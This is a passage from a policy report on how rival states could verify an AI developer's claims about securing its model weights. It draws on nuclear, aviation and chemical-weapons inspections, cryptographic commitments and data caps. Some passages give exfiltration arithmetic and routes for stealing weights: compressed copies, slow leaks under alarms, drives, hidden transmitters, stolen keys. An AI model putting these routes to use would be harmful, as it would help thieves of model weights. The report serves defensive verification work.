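Official texts are vaguer. The EU code requires "an adequate level of cybersecurity" for models and the physical infrastructure around them, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. ALLAI (2025), a Dutch organisation, says the measures the code expects include protecting unreleased model parameters and guarding against insiders. NIST, the American standards agency, is adapting its general catalogue of security controls to AI and invited comments on one outline until February 2026.

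| Larch's claim | Published guidance | What developers have reported |
|---|---|---|
| Only approved hardware decrypts the weights | RAND, SL4: a sealed-off part of the chip holds the key and runs only audited, signed code | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind back the technique, according to Gekker and colleagues |
| Every export of the weights needs two approvals | RAND, SL3: several people, including a senior executive, approve each full copy | Anthropic: a second person must authorise each request for access to the weights |
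| No more than 40 people have standing access | RAND, SL3: limits of 100, 50 or 20 people, depending on the type of access, and no persistent access | Anthropic: permission expires automatically |
| A cap limits outgoing data | RAND, SL4: hardware limits output to, for example, 5% of the size of the weights a year | Anthropic: "preliminary" limits on outgoing bandwidth |
| All 200 machines match an approved configuration | RAND, SL3: frequent comparison with a protected master copy of the software | Anthropic: company devices block software that is not on an approved list |

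Anthropic's account, from May 2025, is the most detailed of these company statements. In a shorter announcement, Anthropic reported more than 100 controls in total. In the longer document, it said it was still "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses", so it could not then have said "every" or "all" as Larch does. The developers' statements about hardware are mostly plans and endorsements, which are weaker evidence than a report that the protection is in place.

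The hardware claim depends heavily on what "approved" means. The technique behind it, confidential computing, keeps data encrypted except inside a protected area of the chip. RAND noted in 2024 that the versions for AI chips did not protect against physical attack. In March 2026 Thiergart and colleagues still found gaps. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, relied on the computer's main processor to isolate memory and verify code, and commercial suppliers still did not account for physical attacks. Larch could therefore be telling the truth about its hardware and still be vulnerable to a thief who gets into the building.

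Larch's limit of forty staff raises a different problem, because RAND's SL3 benchmark allows nobody persistent access. Inspectors could confirm the number exactly, but that would also confirm that the company falls short of the guidance. How much this matters is debatable. Some of RAND's experts insisted that the number of authorised people had to fall to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, unfeasible or unjustified.

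The cap on outgoing data works because the weights are large. Suppose Larch sets it at 100 gigabytes a year, which is 5% of 2 terabytes. A thief who used the whole allowance would need 20 years to take everything. But RAND advises developers to assume that a thief would settle for a compressed copy with 4 bits per weight. If Larch stores its weights at 16 bits each, the compressed copy is 500 gigabytes and the theft takes five years. Part of a model may be dangerous on its own, so RAND suggests treating the effective size as a tenth of the actual size or less. At a tenth, the theft takes two years, and a cap of 5% of the effective size would be 10 gigabytes a year.

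Even the looser cap, a hundred gigabytes a year, is far too low for a public chatbot. It allows about 3 kilobytes a second, or some 500 words of plain text, so Larch has to keep its model in-house. RAND's experts argued heatedly over such limits. Some thought them very useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and harmful to that work.

All five claims could be true and Larch could still fail to stop a capable attacker. For example, two approvers could conspire, or a foreign agency could blackmail them both. Most of the claims are about coverage (they use words such as "only", "every", "no more than" and "all"), so they depend on an honest inventory. Inspectors could examine all 200 declared machines and still miss an undeclared one.

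## Outside reviews of security at nuclear sites, airports and AI companies

Foreign experts have reviewed the protection of nuclear sites since the 1990s and airport security since 2002. AI companies also let outsiders see some of their security, but much less than nuclear sites and airports do. These reviews are a closer precedent for an inspection of Larch than a search for nerve agent is, because the reviewers examine the security itself.

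### Inspectors and advisers

The IAEA carries out both compliance inspections and security reviews. Its Department of Safeguards does the compliance inspections, which look for something a state has promised not to have or do. The department compares a state's reports with what inspectors collect and with other information, such as news stories and tips from other governments (Krawec, 2026, *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*). Inspectors can usually check whether nuclear material has been diverted to weapons without studying the guards, and Article 7 of the Additional Protocol lets the host protect information about physical security.

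In a security review, experts assess whether the guards could stop a thief or a saboteur, so they have to see much that a safeguards inspector doesn't need to see. If they find a gap, the host has to fix it, but the gap doesn't mean the host cheated.

An inspection of Larch would combine the two jobs. The inspectors would study its protection, as security reviewers do, but would report to a suspicious government on whether a claim was true. Krawec assessed 24 IAEA tools, all from safeguards, for possible use on AI. One is the itemised list of nuclear material that a facility must submit. The AI version would list all the hardware in a data centre, giving inspectors a starting point for checking Larch's claim about its 200 machines. Krawec rates this tool's feasibility as low for now, even if the list stays confidential, because no central authority can demand it.

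### Missions to nuclear sites

The IAEA has offered security reviews since 1995 through its advisory service, IPPAS. Missions take place only at a state's request, according to the IAEA's *International Physical Protection Advisory Service (IPPAS)*. The team compares the state's practices with international agreements and the agency's own guidance, reaches its conclusions by consensus and suggests improvements. It always reviews national laws and regulation. The state decides whether the team also visits particular sites or looks at transport.

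The IAEA's *Strengthening Global Nuclear Security Through IPPAS Missions* (2025) lists five modules from which host states can choose: national regulation, nuclear facilities, transport, radioactive material and computer security. A sixth, on accounting for nuclear material, was in preparation in May 2025. A state can therefore ask for advice on physical security without including computer security. Romania included computer security in its 2024 mission. Its team had experts from eight countries, including Germany, Britain and the United States, and one IAEA staff member, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *International experts assess Romania's nuclear security*.

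The service completed its hundredth mission in 2023, in Zambia, and by May 2025 more than 60 countries had hosted one. It has averaged about four missions a year, compared with some 3,000 safeguards activities. The IAEA counted five completed missions in the period covered by its 2025 report, so the pace has not changed much.

At least four nuclear-armed states have hosted these missions. Britain invited a team in 2011 and again in 2016, and the IAEA describes it as the first country with a large nuclear programme to do so. France had its first mission in 2011 and a follow-up in 2018 that covered computer security, according to the IAEA (2018). China hosted a mission in 2017. In 2024 a nine-person team spent 11 days in the United States and visited a reactor facility at Sandia National Laboratories, a nuclear weapons laboratory, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

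The mission to China came closest to a review by a rival. Joseph Sandoval, an employee of the American weapons laboratory Sandia, led a team of eight in a two-week review of how China protects its nuclear material, as Zhao (2017) reported in *International agency commends nation's nuclear security*. This is good evidence that a state will sometimes show its defences to an expert from a rival country.

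However, the conditions were very favourable. The Chinese government had asked for the mission, and the site the team visited was Fangjiashan, a nuclear power plant (IAEA, 2017). Since China could have cancelled the mission, it presumably had a say in who came. Both governments also wanted to stop anyone from stealing nuclear material for a terrorist attack. The United States has plenty of reactor fuel and little reason to steal China's, but either country could gain a lot from a copy of the other's best AI model.

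Other governments learn very little from these missions because the IAEA treats the reports as highly confidential. Since 2016 it has kept a database of good practices that teams have noticed, which now has more than 500 entries. It adds an entry only with the host's permission, and only officials designated by their states can use the database. The database doesn't tell foreign governments about a host's weaknesses.

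Secrecy also makes the service hard to evaluate. The IAEA reports that its missions have led to tangible improvements, and the head of Bulgaria's nuclear regulator credited them with improving regulation and the protection of the country's facilities. Both have an interest in the missions looking successful, and outsiders cannot compare the recommendations with what the hosts did. Still, states keep inviting teams, and some invite them back, so they probably find the advice useful and the confidentiality adequate.

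### Audits of airport security

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for air travel, runs a Universal Security Audit Programme that is much closer to a treaty inspection. The programme began in 2002 and applies to all 193 member states. Each state signs a memorandum of understanding with the agency but keeps the authority to decide how to fix any problems, according to ICAO's *USAP Principles*.

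ICAO chooses which states to audit, largely by risk, and which airports to visit. It gives at least 120 days' notice, according to ICAO's *USAP-CMA Activity Process Audit Preparation* (2026), a set of training slides for national officials. An ICAO employee leads the team, and the other members come from a roster of certified auditors lent by governments and regional organisations. No one may join the team if they have helped the state with its security, or overseen it for an authority, in the previous 24 months.

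The state learns the auditors' names two months ahead and may comment on them, but the slides mention no right of veto. ICAO also considers how near the auditors live. This saves money but could bring in people from neighbouring countries, which are often rivals.

Before the visit, the state fills in a questionnaire and sends its security laws, programmes and procedures. The auditors then read documents, interview staff and watch security measures in operation, at night if necessary. ICAO's *USAP-CMA Activity Process Conduct* (2024) lists what they look at, such as airport passes, background checks, the screening of staff and vehicles, and the minimum detection settings of screening equipment. States show foreign auditors these settings even though they would greatly help someone trying to smuggle a weapon on board.

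The auditors do everything openly and with the state's approval. An official should accompany them on visits to companies, and they may not run covert tests, such as trying to carry a dummy bomb through a checkpoint. So they can establish that a control exists and that staff apply it when auditors are watching. They do not try to find out whether the control would stop a capable attacker, which is the hardest of the four kinds of claim to verify.

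Each audit question relates to one international standard. If the state cannot produce evidence that it meets the standard, the auditors will normally record a deficiency. This rule is stricter than the chemical treaty's duty to make every reasonable effort. If inspectors applied ICAO's rule to Larch, the company could cover any of its screens, but it would fail on any claim it had not supported with evidence.

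ICAO audits a government's supervision of aviation security, and it visits airports and airlines mainly to check that supervision. An AI agreement could copy this by having foreign inspectors examine how Larch's government checks Larch, and visit the company only to see whether those checks were real. The inspectors would then need to see much less of Larch's network. But the government would first have to supervise its developers closely, and a rival country would be relying on the honesty of officials who have strong reasons to protect a national champion.

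### Telling other states about a gap

The audited state receives draft findings on the last day and a confidential report within 60 days. It then has another 60 days to submit a plan to fix the problems found, according to ICAO's *The Audit Process*. Other members see two charts on a secure website. One shows how well the state runs the eight main elements of its oversight system, and the other shows how far it complies with ICAO's security standards.

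ICAO's *Limited Transparency and Significant Security Concerns* describes a faster procedure for serious gaps. It applies when a state lets flights continue despite protection so poor that it puts aviation at immediate risk. The audit team tells the state about the problem during the audit. If an ICAO committee confirms it, the state receives written notice within 15 days of the final debriefing and then has at most 15 days to act. If the concern remains unresolved, ICAO tells all members that the state has a serious concern, but gives no details. If three months pass without a solution, ICAO also publishes the area of security concerned, according to its *USAP-CMA Activity Process Audit Report* (2026). A board chaired by the Secretary General follows such cases and can refer them to ICAO's governing council.

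A similar deadline would suit an inspection of Larch, because it would give the company a limited time to fix a flaw before a rival heard of it. Fifteen days would be enough to install an update but far too few to replace insecure chips. An agreement could easily set a longer limit for hardware.

Announcing a security gap, even without details, is riskier for an AI developer than for an airport. Other governments can use ICAO's warning to protect their own passengers, for instance by checking arriving flights more carefully. A warning about Larch would give partner governments a reason to stop sharing models with it, but every intelligence service would also learn that Larch was currently vulnerable.

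ICAO's results suggest that the threat of disclosure gets many states, but not all, to deal with serious concerns. According to ICAO (2025), states dealt with 17 suspected serious concerns between 2022 and 2024 before the agency disclosed them, but 24 confirmed concerns remained unresolved in 11 states at the end of 2024.

ICAO carried out 84 audits in those three years. China and the United States had theirs in 2023, and India and Pakistan in 2024. Thirteen of the 84 audits only reviewed documents, and ICAO did not say which, so auditors may not have visited an airport in all four countries. Even so, rival states have accepted the same auditor, questions and disclosure rules.

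States asked to postpone about 30% of the ICAO security audits, often too late for ICAO to arrange a replacement. Repeated postponement can bring a state before the review board, but ICAO cannot send a team without the state's consent. Governments would probably postpone inspections of their most valuable AI company at least as often, since they already postpone audits that help protect their own passengers.

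### What outsiders see at AI companies

Most outside assessments of AI companies rely on public information and products that anyone can use, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). When a company gives assessors more access, it usually does so under a private contract whose terms the public rarely sees. The company can strongly influence when the assessment takes place, what it covers and which results become public.

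Business customers often ask a supplier for a SOC 2 report, in which an accountancy firm examines the controls that protect data, or for certification under ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. The supplier hires the assessor and decides which systems the assessment covers. The report or certificate may therefore be accurate but not cover the machines that hold an AI model's weights.

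Government bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute have mostly tested what models can do and how well their safeguards resist misuse, rather than whether somebody could steal the models. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publicly describe how they secure unreleased weights, but it does not require an outside audit of that security.

Brundage and colleagues want independent auditors to verify developers' claims about safety and security and to judge their practices against relevant standards. Theft of a model falls within the scope, as do misuse, unintended behaviour and wider social harms. Some of the contributors work for organisations that test or certify products and could gain business from the idea. They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit can justify:

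| Level | What auditors can do | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Assess particular systems, relying heavily on what the company provides | The best of current practice, and the recommended minimum for frontier developers |
| AAL-2 | See more confidential information, rely less on the company's word and look at risks across the company | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
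| AAL-3 | Take less for granted and examine the company's systems and procedures more fully | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Rule out material deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Auditors would interview staff and see the inside of models, records of decisions, and how the company allocates its computing power. Their access would depend on the audit's scope and level of assurance. To protect secrets, the company could show some information to only part of the team, on its own premises and under a strict non-disclosure agreement. An AI system could analyse or summarise anything too sensitive even for that, and the auditors would see only the result.

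These arrangements would be much weaker between hostile states. A company can sue an auditor who breaks a non-disclosure agreement, but it has little hope of suing a foreign inspector who goes home and briefs an intelligence service. If an AI model summarized the records, inspectors would not see the raw versions, but both governments would have to trust the model, and the host could still doctor the records beforehand.

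Other parts of the proposal would transfer more easily. Findings would lapse automatically once the assumptions behind them no longer held, and software would monitor fast-moving systems for changes. Larch's claim that all 200 machines match an approved configuration is well suited to such monitoring because a computer can repeat the comparison every hour. Brundage and colleagues also suggest cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors, which would stop a competitor from hiring an inspector straight after a visit.

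The company's board and executives, and sometimes a regulator, would get the full report, while the public would get a summary or a redacted version. An international agreement would have to specify which version the rival government received. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would give it the full report.

### When the reviewer is a rival

The existing reviews differ in how much control they leave to the host:

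| Review | Who decides that it happens | Who picks the reviewers | Could a rival's expert take part? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA advisory mission | The host state | Probably the IAEA, with the host's agreement | Yes, as in China | Advice |
| ICAO audit | ICAO, though the state can delay it | ICAO, after hearing the state's comments | Yes | A check against standards, with recommendations |
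| Commercial certificate | The company, often to satisfy customers | The company | Very unlikely | A judgement on the systems the company included |
| Audit proposed by Brundage and colleagues | Companies, pushed by insurers, customers or governments | The company, under rules against shopping for a lenient auditor | No, auditors must be free of political influence | A test of claims and an assessment of practices |

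The nuclear and airport reviews show that foreigners can examine working defences for decades without governments finding the risk intolerable. In both cases, though, the host wants the reviewers to find its weaknesses, because it will suffer if a terrorist finds them first. Larch also wants to know its weaknesses, but it can hire its own experts to find them. Its only gain from letting a rival's inspectors find them is whatever its government was promised in return.

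An adviser's usefulness also depends on how frank the host is. A plant manager can tell an IAEA team that a camera has been broken for a year because the team's report will stay confidential, but would probably keep quiet if the report went to a hostile government. An AI agreement should therefore use different people and separate reports for advice and verification. Otherwise the host will stop asking for advice and will give inspectors only rehearsed answers.

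Neither the IAEA's missions nor ICAO's audits are designed to catch a host that tries to deceive them. The host knows well in advance when the visitors are coming and what they plan to look at, and ICAO's auditors may not test anything in secret. That is reasonable when a host that hid problems would mainly be fooling itself. A government that suspects its rival of lying about AI security would need something like AAL-4, and Brundage and colleagues do not think auditors can yet provide that, even at a company that opens its records to them.

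## Negotiated perimeters, notice and exit monitoring

ICAO gives states at least 120 days to prepare for its auditors. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an accused state may learn which site the inspectors want to see only 12 hours before they land. The inspectors still have to get from the airport to the site and agree on its boundary, which can take days.

### From notice to entry

Most deadlines in Part X of the Chemical Weapons Convention run from the inspectors' arrival at the point of entry, usually an airport, which the requesting state names in its request. The OPCW's Director-General acknowledges the request within an hour and must tell the accused state the location of the inspection site at least 12 hours before the inspectors reach the point of entry. The table gives the latest time for each step at an undeclared site, assuming the minimum notice.

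| Step | Hours after arrival in the country | Hours after notice |
|---|---|---|
| The host learns the location | 12 hours before | 0 |
| The inspectors reach the point of entry | 0 | 12 |
| The host starts recording vehicles that leave the site | 12 | 24 |
| The host accepts the requested perimeter or offers an alternative | 24 | 36 |
| The inspectors reach the perimeter | 36 | 48 |
| Talks about the perimeter end and the inspectors get access | 108 | 120 |
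| The inspection ends, unless the host agrees to extend it | 192 | 204 |

The 108-hour limit consists of 36 hours to reach the perimeter and 72 hours to negotiate it. With 12 hours' notice, a host that uses every deadline has 120 hours, or five days, between notice and entry to prepare for an inspection that lasts at most 84 hours.

The wait is much shorter at a declared facility. If the boundary in the state's declaration contains the requested one, the declared boundary applies automatically. The host must bring the team there within 24 hours of its arrival in the country, and at most sites the briefing and planning may take no more than another three hours. Including the 12 hours between notice and arrival, the total is 39 hours from notice to entry. At sites declared as places for developing chemical weapons, such as old laboratories and test ranges, the briefing and planning may take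 up to 12 hours, which brings the total to 48.

Larch, the fictional developer, would be a declared facility, since its government has already agreed to inspections there. Thirty-nine hours is longer than the day's notice the IAEA usually gives, and computer records can be changed much faster than that. An administrator could cut a list of 60 authorised employees to 40 long before the inspectors arrived.

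### Drawing the line

The requesting state draws the requested perimeter, if possible on a diagram with geographic coordinates. The line must run at least 10 metres outside any building, and it may not cut through an existing security enclosure such as a fenced compound. If the requesting state wants to include a compound, the line must also run at least 10 metres outside the fence. The inspectors redraw any line that breaks these rules.

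A host that objects to the requested perimeter can propose an alternative, but it must contain the whole of the requested one, so the host cannot leave out an inconvenient building. The alternative should also stay close to the requested perimeter. The host should try to meet at least two of three conditions: the enclosed area is not much larger, the distance between the two perimeters is short and uniform, and part of the requested perimeter is visible from the alternative. If the two sides still disagree 72 hours after the team reaches the site, the host's alternative becomes the final perimeter.

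Negotiating the perimeter gains the host only time and distance, because the inspectors keep their right to managed access inside the requested perimeter. The distance matters because inspectors can start work outside the negotiated perimeter as soon as they reach it. In a band up to 50 metres wide, they may take air, soil and effluent samples and point monitoring instruments at the site.

An AI agreement should drop the right to use such instruments. Electronic equipment emits signals that can reveal what it is processing, which is why Thiergart and colleagues want shielding around the most sensitive machines. A rival's inspectors with a directional antenna 50 metres from Larch's servers would be well placed to spy, but they would learn nothing about who is allowed to copy the weights.

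### Watching the gates

Exit monitoring is meant to stop a host from moving evidence out before the inspectors get in. The host must start recording every vehicle that leaves the requested perimeter, by land, air or water, no later than 12 hours after the team arrives in the country. It can keep traffic logs, take photographs or video, or use chemical detection equipment that the team provides. It can also let some of the inspectors do the recording.

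When the team reaches the perimeter, it takes over the logs and cameras, working from the 50-metre band. Inspectors can go under escort to any part of the perimeter to look for other exits, and can search departing vehicles under managed access. The two sides can also agree on sensors or chemical sampling. Monitoring may continue throughout the inspection, as long as it does not unreasonably disrupt the site's normal work.

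The inspectors may not search people who leave, their personal cars, or anyone or anything coming in. The host also does not have to record anything for the first 24 hours after the minimum notice.

These gaps are probably tolerable at a chemical plant, because an employee could not carry the evidence out in a coat pocket. Moving drums takes a lorry, a production line takes a long time to dismantle, and residues stay behind in the pipes.

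Data is much easier to move. Larch's 2 terabytes of weights fit on a portable drive, and Part X would let an employee walk out with it. Someone could also send the weights over an ordinary 10-gigabit connection in about 27 minutes. Copying leaves the original in place, so nobody would find anything missing.

But a developer trying to cheat would rarely need to move anything off the site. It could delete awkward entries from the approval log or switch on a control that had been off all year, and a camera at the gate would record nothing unusual. Exit monitoring would still help inspectors catch the removal of hardware, such as an undeclared server holding a spare copy of the weights.

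Most elements of Part X have a rough equivalent for Larch:

| Chemical inspection | Equivalent at Larch |
|---|---|
| Notice of the site's location | Notice of the data centre concerned, with an immediate demand to fix the contents of logs and settings |
| Requested perimeter | A boundary around every machine that can reach the weights |
| Ban on cutting through security enclosures | A ban on splitting a group of machines that share one set of access controls |
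| Alternative perimeter that contains the requested one | A wider boundary, such as the whole site's connection to the outside |
| Vehicle logs and video | Meters on outgoing lines, and a register of drives and servers that leave |
| 50-metre band | A room where the outgoing lines leave the site, with no directional instruments |
| No searches of people leaving | Searches for storage devices by Larch's own guards while inspectors watch |

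The wider boundary could help both sides. If all the traffic leaving a site stays under a cap, so does the traffic from the machines that hold the weights, and the inspectors don't need to know which machines those are. The drawback is that the cap also restricts everyone else on the site.

### Where an AI developer ends

A chemical plant usually has a fence, but a large AI developer may not own the buildings it uses. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes the arrangements Anthropic disclosed before its stock market listing. The company gets computing power mainly from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and has agreed to buy up to $120.5 billion worth from SpaceX through 2029. Its own software distributes work among the suppliers' different chips. Anthropic has also begun to set up its own data centres, but outside partners will provide and manage the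 buildings.

Suppose Larch rents one of its three sites from a cloud provider, and some of the 40 employees with standing access work from home. The requesting state could define Larch's boundary by its buildings, by its network or by who holds the decryption keys.

Buildings are the easiest to find and walk around. But the 10-metre rule would put the perimeter around the cloud provider's entire data centre, including the machines of customers who have nothing to do with Larch. The provider would have its own secrets to protect and might be a competitor. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all compete with Anthropic, invest in it and buy its products, and Anthropic has warned investors that these companies could learn about its business from its use of their computers. If the data centre is abroad, a second government has to let the inspectors in. Part X covers this case by requiring the request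 to name the "Host State" separately. Employees' homes would fall outside the perimeter, and a request to include them would mean asking for the addresses of the people most worth bribing.

A network boundary follows the connections between machines, wherever the machines are. Harack and colleagues call such a boundary a digital perimeter if no data can cross it without the other side noticing. They suggest that a host could cut the machines off from the outside completely, track all traffic with special hardware, force it through agreed encryption, or combine tracking with encryption.

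The design by Thiergart and colleagues includes a nearly ready-made version, the Weight Enclave. This isolated part of the network sits inside a single building and contains every system with direct access to the weights. Researchers in remote offices can work on the wider network, which also has no outside connections, but their offices must meet the same security standard. Larch's employees would therefore have to give up direct access to the weights from home, because otherwise the boundary would have to include their laptops and arguably the rooms they work in.

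The inspectors could then concentrate on the gateway between the enclave and everything else. *AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021) proposed something similar for military drones. All instructions to a sensitive part, such as the weapons, would pass through one simple checkpoint. Inspectors would examine the checkpoint and the weapons software but not, for example, the fuel system. This approach greatly reduces what the host has to show. However, the inspectors must still make sure that no other route exists, and the obvious way to do that is to ask for the full network diagram.

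A boundary defined by decryption keys contains every person and machine that can decrypt the weights. It excludes encrypted copies in rented storage, because a thief cannot use them without a key. This works well for storage, but a machine must decrypt the weights to run the model. A forum post, *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, argues that a competent espionage team at a cloud provider, with unlimited physical access to such a machine, could extract the weights fairly easily. The post does not demonstrate such a theft, but RAND and Thiergart and colleagues also found that the encryption built into AI chips did not protect against physical attack. The boundary should therefore include the provider's technicians.

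Anthropic said in 2025 that outside hosts must apply security controls equivalent to its own, including audit logs and protection against insiders. That is sensible, but it means inspectors have a second company to check. Keys are also so small, typically 256 bits, that an employee could write one on a slip of paper. A list of the people who hold keys would be very useful to a foreign recruiter.

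The network boundary is probably the best main perimeter, because inspectors can measure what crosses it. The building matters mainly for controlling what people carry in and out, and encryption keys matter mainly for protecting copies stored elsewhere. This arrangement suits a company like Larch, which uses its model only internally and could keep the weights in a few closed enclaves. A developer that serves the public from several suppliers' data centres would have to defend a separate boundary at each one and demonstrate it to inspectors.

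### Freezing the records at notice

Larch could alter its records in minutes, long before any inspector reached the gateway. A cryptographic commitment made at the moment of notice can fix the contents of those records without revealing them.

The method uses a hash function, which turns any file into a short string of characters. In Mittelsteadt's example, the 39,808 words of the Book of Genesis become a string of 64 characters. The same file always produces the same string, but changing a single letter produces a completely different one. Nobody can feasibly work back from the string to the file, or find a second file with the same string.

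The idea has a long history in arms control. According to *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025), the American physicist Richard Garwin proposed in 1990 that commitments be used to declare NATO and Soviet forces in Europe. *Demonstrative Verification Report* (2025), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, suggested protected declarations for a limit on missiles in silos. In *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (2019), Philippe, Glaser and Felten designed a system in which a state commits to a complete list of its military sites at the start and reveals it in stages. The state thus avoids handing over valuable military information too early, and Larch faces a similar problem.

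At Larch, the procedure could work like this:

1. The inspectorate sends its notice with a new random number.
2. Larch's software collects the agreed records, such as the access lists, the approval log, the gateway's settings and the configuration of each of the 200 machines.
3. The software adds the inspectorate's number and a secret random number of its own to each record, then hashes the result.
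4. Larch sends the hashes to the inspectorate within, say, 15 minutes.
5. When the inspectors arrive, they ask for particular records. Larch shows them those records and the matching secret numbers, and they check that the hashes agree.

The 2018 version of the escrow paper uses both random numbers. The inspectorate's number shows that Larch made the commitment after the notice. Larch's secret number prevents an inspector from hashing every likely value of a setting until one matches.

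Once Larch has sent the hashes, it can install updates and keep working, because inspectors can still check the earlier settings against the hashes. They can later ask for both versions and see what changed. The 39 hours before entry then matter much less, at least for digital records. Larch could still unplug a cable or remove a server, so the inspectors would also need the register of hardware leaving the site.

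A commitment fixes false records as firmly as true ones, so Larch could keep a doctored access list ready for the day the notice arrived. One remedy is to require commitments all year, for instance every hour. Harack and colleagues propose network equipment that logs traffic and sends the other side a continuous stream of commitments. To cheat, Larch would have to falsify its records constantly and keep them consistent with one another, without knowing which ones the inspectors would open. That is much harder than preparing one false list, but a determined government could help a company do it. Inspectors would therefore need to compare some of the records with the machines themselves.

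Larch might also leave a machine out of its records. A commitment cannot reveal the omission, but it can stop Larch from covering it up later. If inspectors found a 201st machine, they could ask Larch to prove that it was in the committed records. The 2018 escrow paper describes the same check for a suspected nuclear weapons site in North Korea, and combines the escrow with challenge inspections because the site must still be found.

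### Checking a cap on outgoing data

Larch's cap on outgoing data is a good test of these ideas because it applies at a boundary. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, a thief cannot have taken more than that, whatever the method of attack. Even data hidden inside an innocent-looking answer counts towards the cap.

The cap of 100 gigabytes a year averages about 25 kilobits a second. Suppose Larch finds this unworkable and sets the limit at 10 megabits a second, about 400 times as much. A complete copy of the weights is two terabytes, or 16 trillion bits, so sending it out at the new limit would take 1.6 million seconds, or about 18.5 days.

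A compressed copy would take much less time to send out. The 500-gigabyte version, at 4 bits per weight, would take about 4.6 days, less than the five days that can pass between notice and entry at an undeclared site. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites preliminary work suggesting that a thief who can retrain the model afterwards could probably use a copy with about 1 bit per weight, which would take 28 hours to send out.

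A speed limit on its own therefore only gives somebody time to notice a theft. Anthropic describes its own limits this way, and hopes eventually to make them low enough that a thief would very probably be caught before finishing. A line that ran at full speed for days should set off an alarm, but a patient thief could use a tenth of the capacity and take the full copy in six months. So Larch should also have a limit on the yearly total, as in its original claim.

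The less Larch's staff need to send out, the lower it can set the cap. Thiergart and colleagues suggest doing data-heavy work inside the enclave and removing the model's written reasoning from its answers before they leave. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* points out that text compresses much better than weights, so a developer could compress the answers and tighten the cap. In its most extreme design, the strongest model only answers questions, using a limited number of bits, and a weaker model outside writes the full text.

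To trust the cap, inspectors would first have to see every line that leaves the enclave. They could follow the cables along the outside of its walls without learning how the machines inside are connected. They would then want to see that hardware enforces the limit, because an administrator could change a software setting as soon as the inspectors left. Larch could demonstrate the limit by sending a gigabyte of random data to a computer the inspectors had brought. At 10 megabits a second, the transfer should take at least 13 minutes and 20 seconds.

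The test shows only how the line behaved that day. To cover the rest of the year, the two governments could install a sealed meter that both had examined. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, discuss a network tap that intercepts data passing between AI chips so that other equipment can check what the chips are doing. They warn that many of the technologies for verifying AI agreements have yet to be built or tested under attack. A meter for Larch would be much simpler than the tap because it only has to count bits. Larch could place it where the traffic is already encrypted, so that even a bugged meter would capture only scrambled data. The meter would still reveal when the company was busy, unless it reported only monthly totals.

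Even simple equipment may take years to agree on. Harack and colleagues note that work on the devices used to check missiles leaving a Soviet factory began years before the United States and the Soviet Union signed the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles.

The meter would also miss several routes out:

- An employee could carry out a drive, which is why the guards' searches matter.
- Larch may have a legitimate reason to ship drives. Thiergart and colleagues require transfers too large for the cap to travel on encrypted physical media.
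- Somebody could hide a transmitter in the enclave. Harack and colleagues say the host would have to show that no other equipment inside can send a signal out, and that this is getting harder as devices shrink.
- A backup outside the enclave would never cross the metered line.
- Some secrets are small enough to fit easily under any workable cap, including training methods and decryption keys.

A thief who intercepts a shipped drive has the encrypted weights and needs only the 256-bit key, which would pass through a 10-megabit line in far less than a thousandth of a second. The cap therefore offers much less protection unless inspectors can also confirm Larch's claim that only approved hardware can decrypt the weights.

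## Shrouding and tests that return only an answer

Inspectors cannot tell by looking whether only approved hardware decrypts Larch's weights, because a server running approved software looks the same as one running any other software. They need a test that shows whether the claim is true and reveals very little else. Arms inspectors have used such tests since the 1980s, mostly with canvas, seals and neutron counters.

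### One property at a time

The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a host lift a shroud partway, or limit the analysis of a sample to listed chemicals. In each case the two sides look for one property that would resolve the concern, and the host hides everything else. The method fails if the property doesn't resolve the concern, or if the host can use the concealment to fake it.

### Counting warheads under covers

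Washington and Moscow needed covers for their missile treaty inspections that could not be used to fake a result. The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), signed in 1991, attributed a number of warheads to each type of missile, and inspectors had to check that a missile carried no more than that. Each warhead sits in a reentry vehicle, a shell that protects it as it reenters the atmosphere, and neither government wanted the other to study the design.

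The U.S. State Department's *Procedures for Reentry Vehicle Inspections* let the host cover the reentry vehicles as long as the covers did not hamper the count. Inspectors could look at the covers beforehand and measure the hard ones, then had up to 15 minutes to view the front of the missile from at most five metres away. If the host declared that an object there was not a reentry vehicle, it had to demonstrate this "to the satisfaction of the inspectors", a much stiffer standard than the chemical treaty's "every reasonable effort". For other covered objects, the State Department's *Annex 1 to the Inspection Protocol* had the escort remove the cover partially "or, if necessary, completely", whereas a host under the chemical treaty decides for itself whether to lift a shroud.

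The covers could still cause problems. The U.S. Department of Defense's *JCIC Coordinated Plenary Statement on Reentry Vehicle Inspections of SS-25 ICBMs* (2007) describes a separate arrangement for Russia's SS-25, a mobile missile with a single warhead. In February 2006 Russia demonstrated the missile's cover to American inspectors, and both sides recorded its dimensions, including a length of 229 centimetres. At later inspections, the Americans would measure the cover again and accept it if each figure was within 5% of the original. They would seal a wire threaded through the rear frame, so that nobody could take the frame apart, and seal a cord whose ends stayed visible while the cover was on the missile. Afterwards they would check all the seals. If everything matched, they would put an asterisk beside the usual yes-or-no question in their report and explain that they had "indirectly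 confirmed" the number of warheads.

The Americans had presumably doubted whether the older procedure could rule out a second warhead under the cover. When a host uses a shroud, inspectors have to inspect the shroud too, because it becomes part of the evidence.

### Counting neutrons

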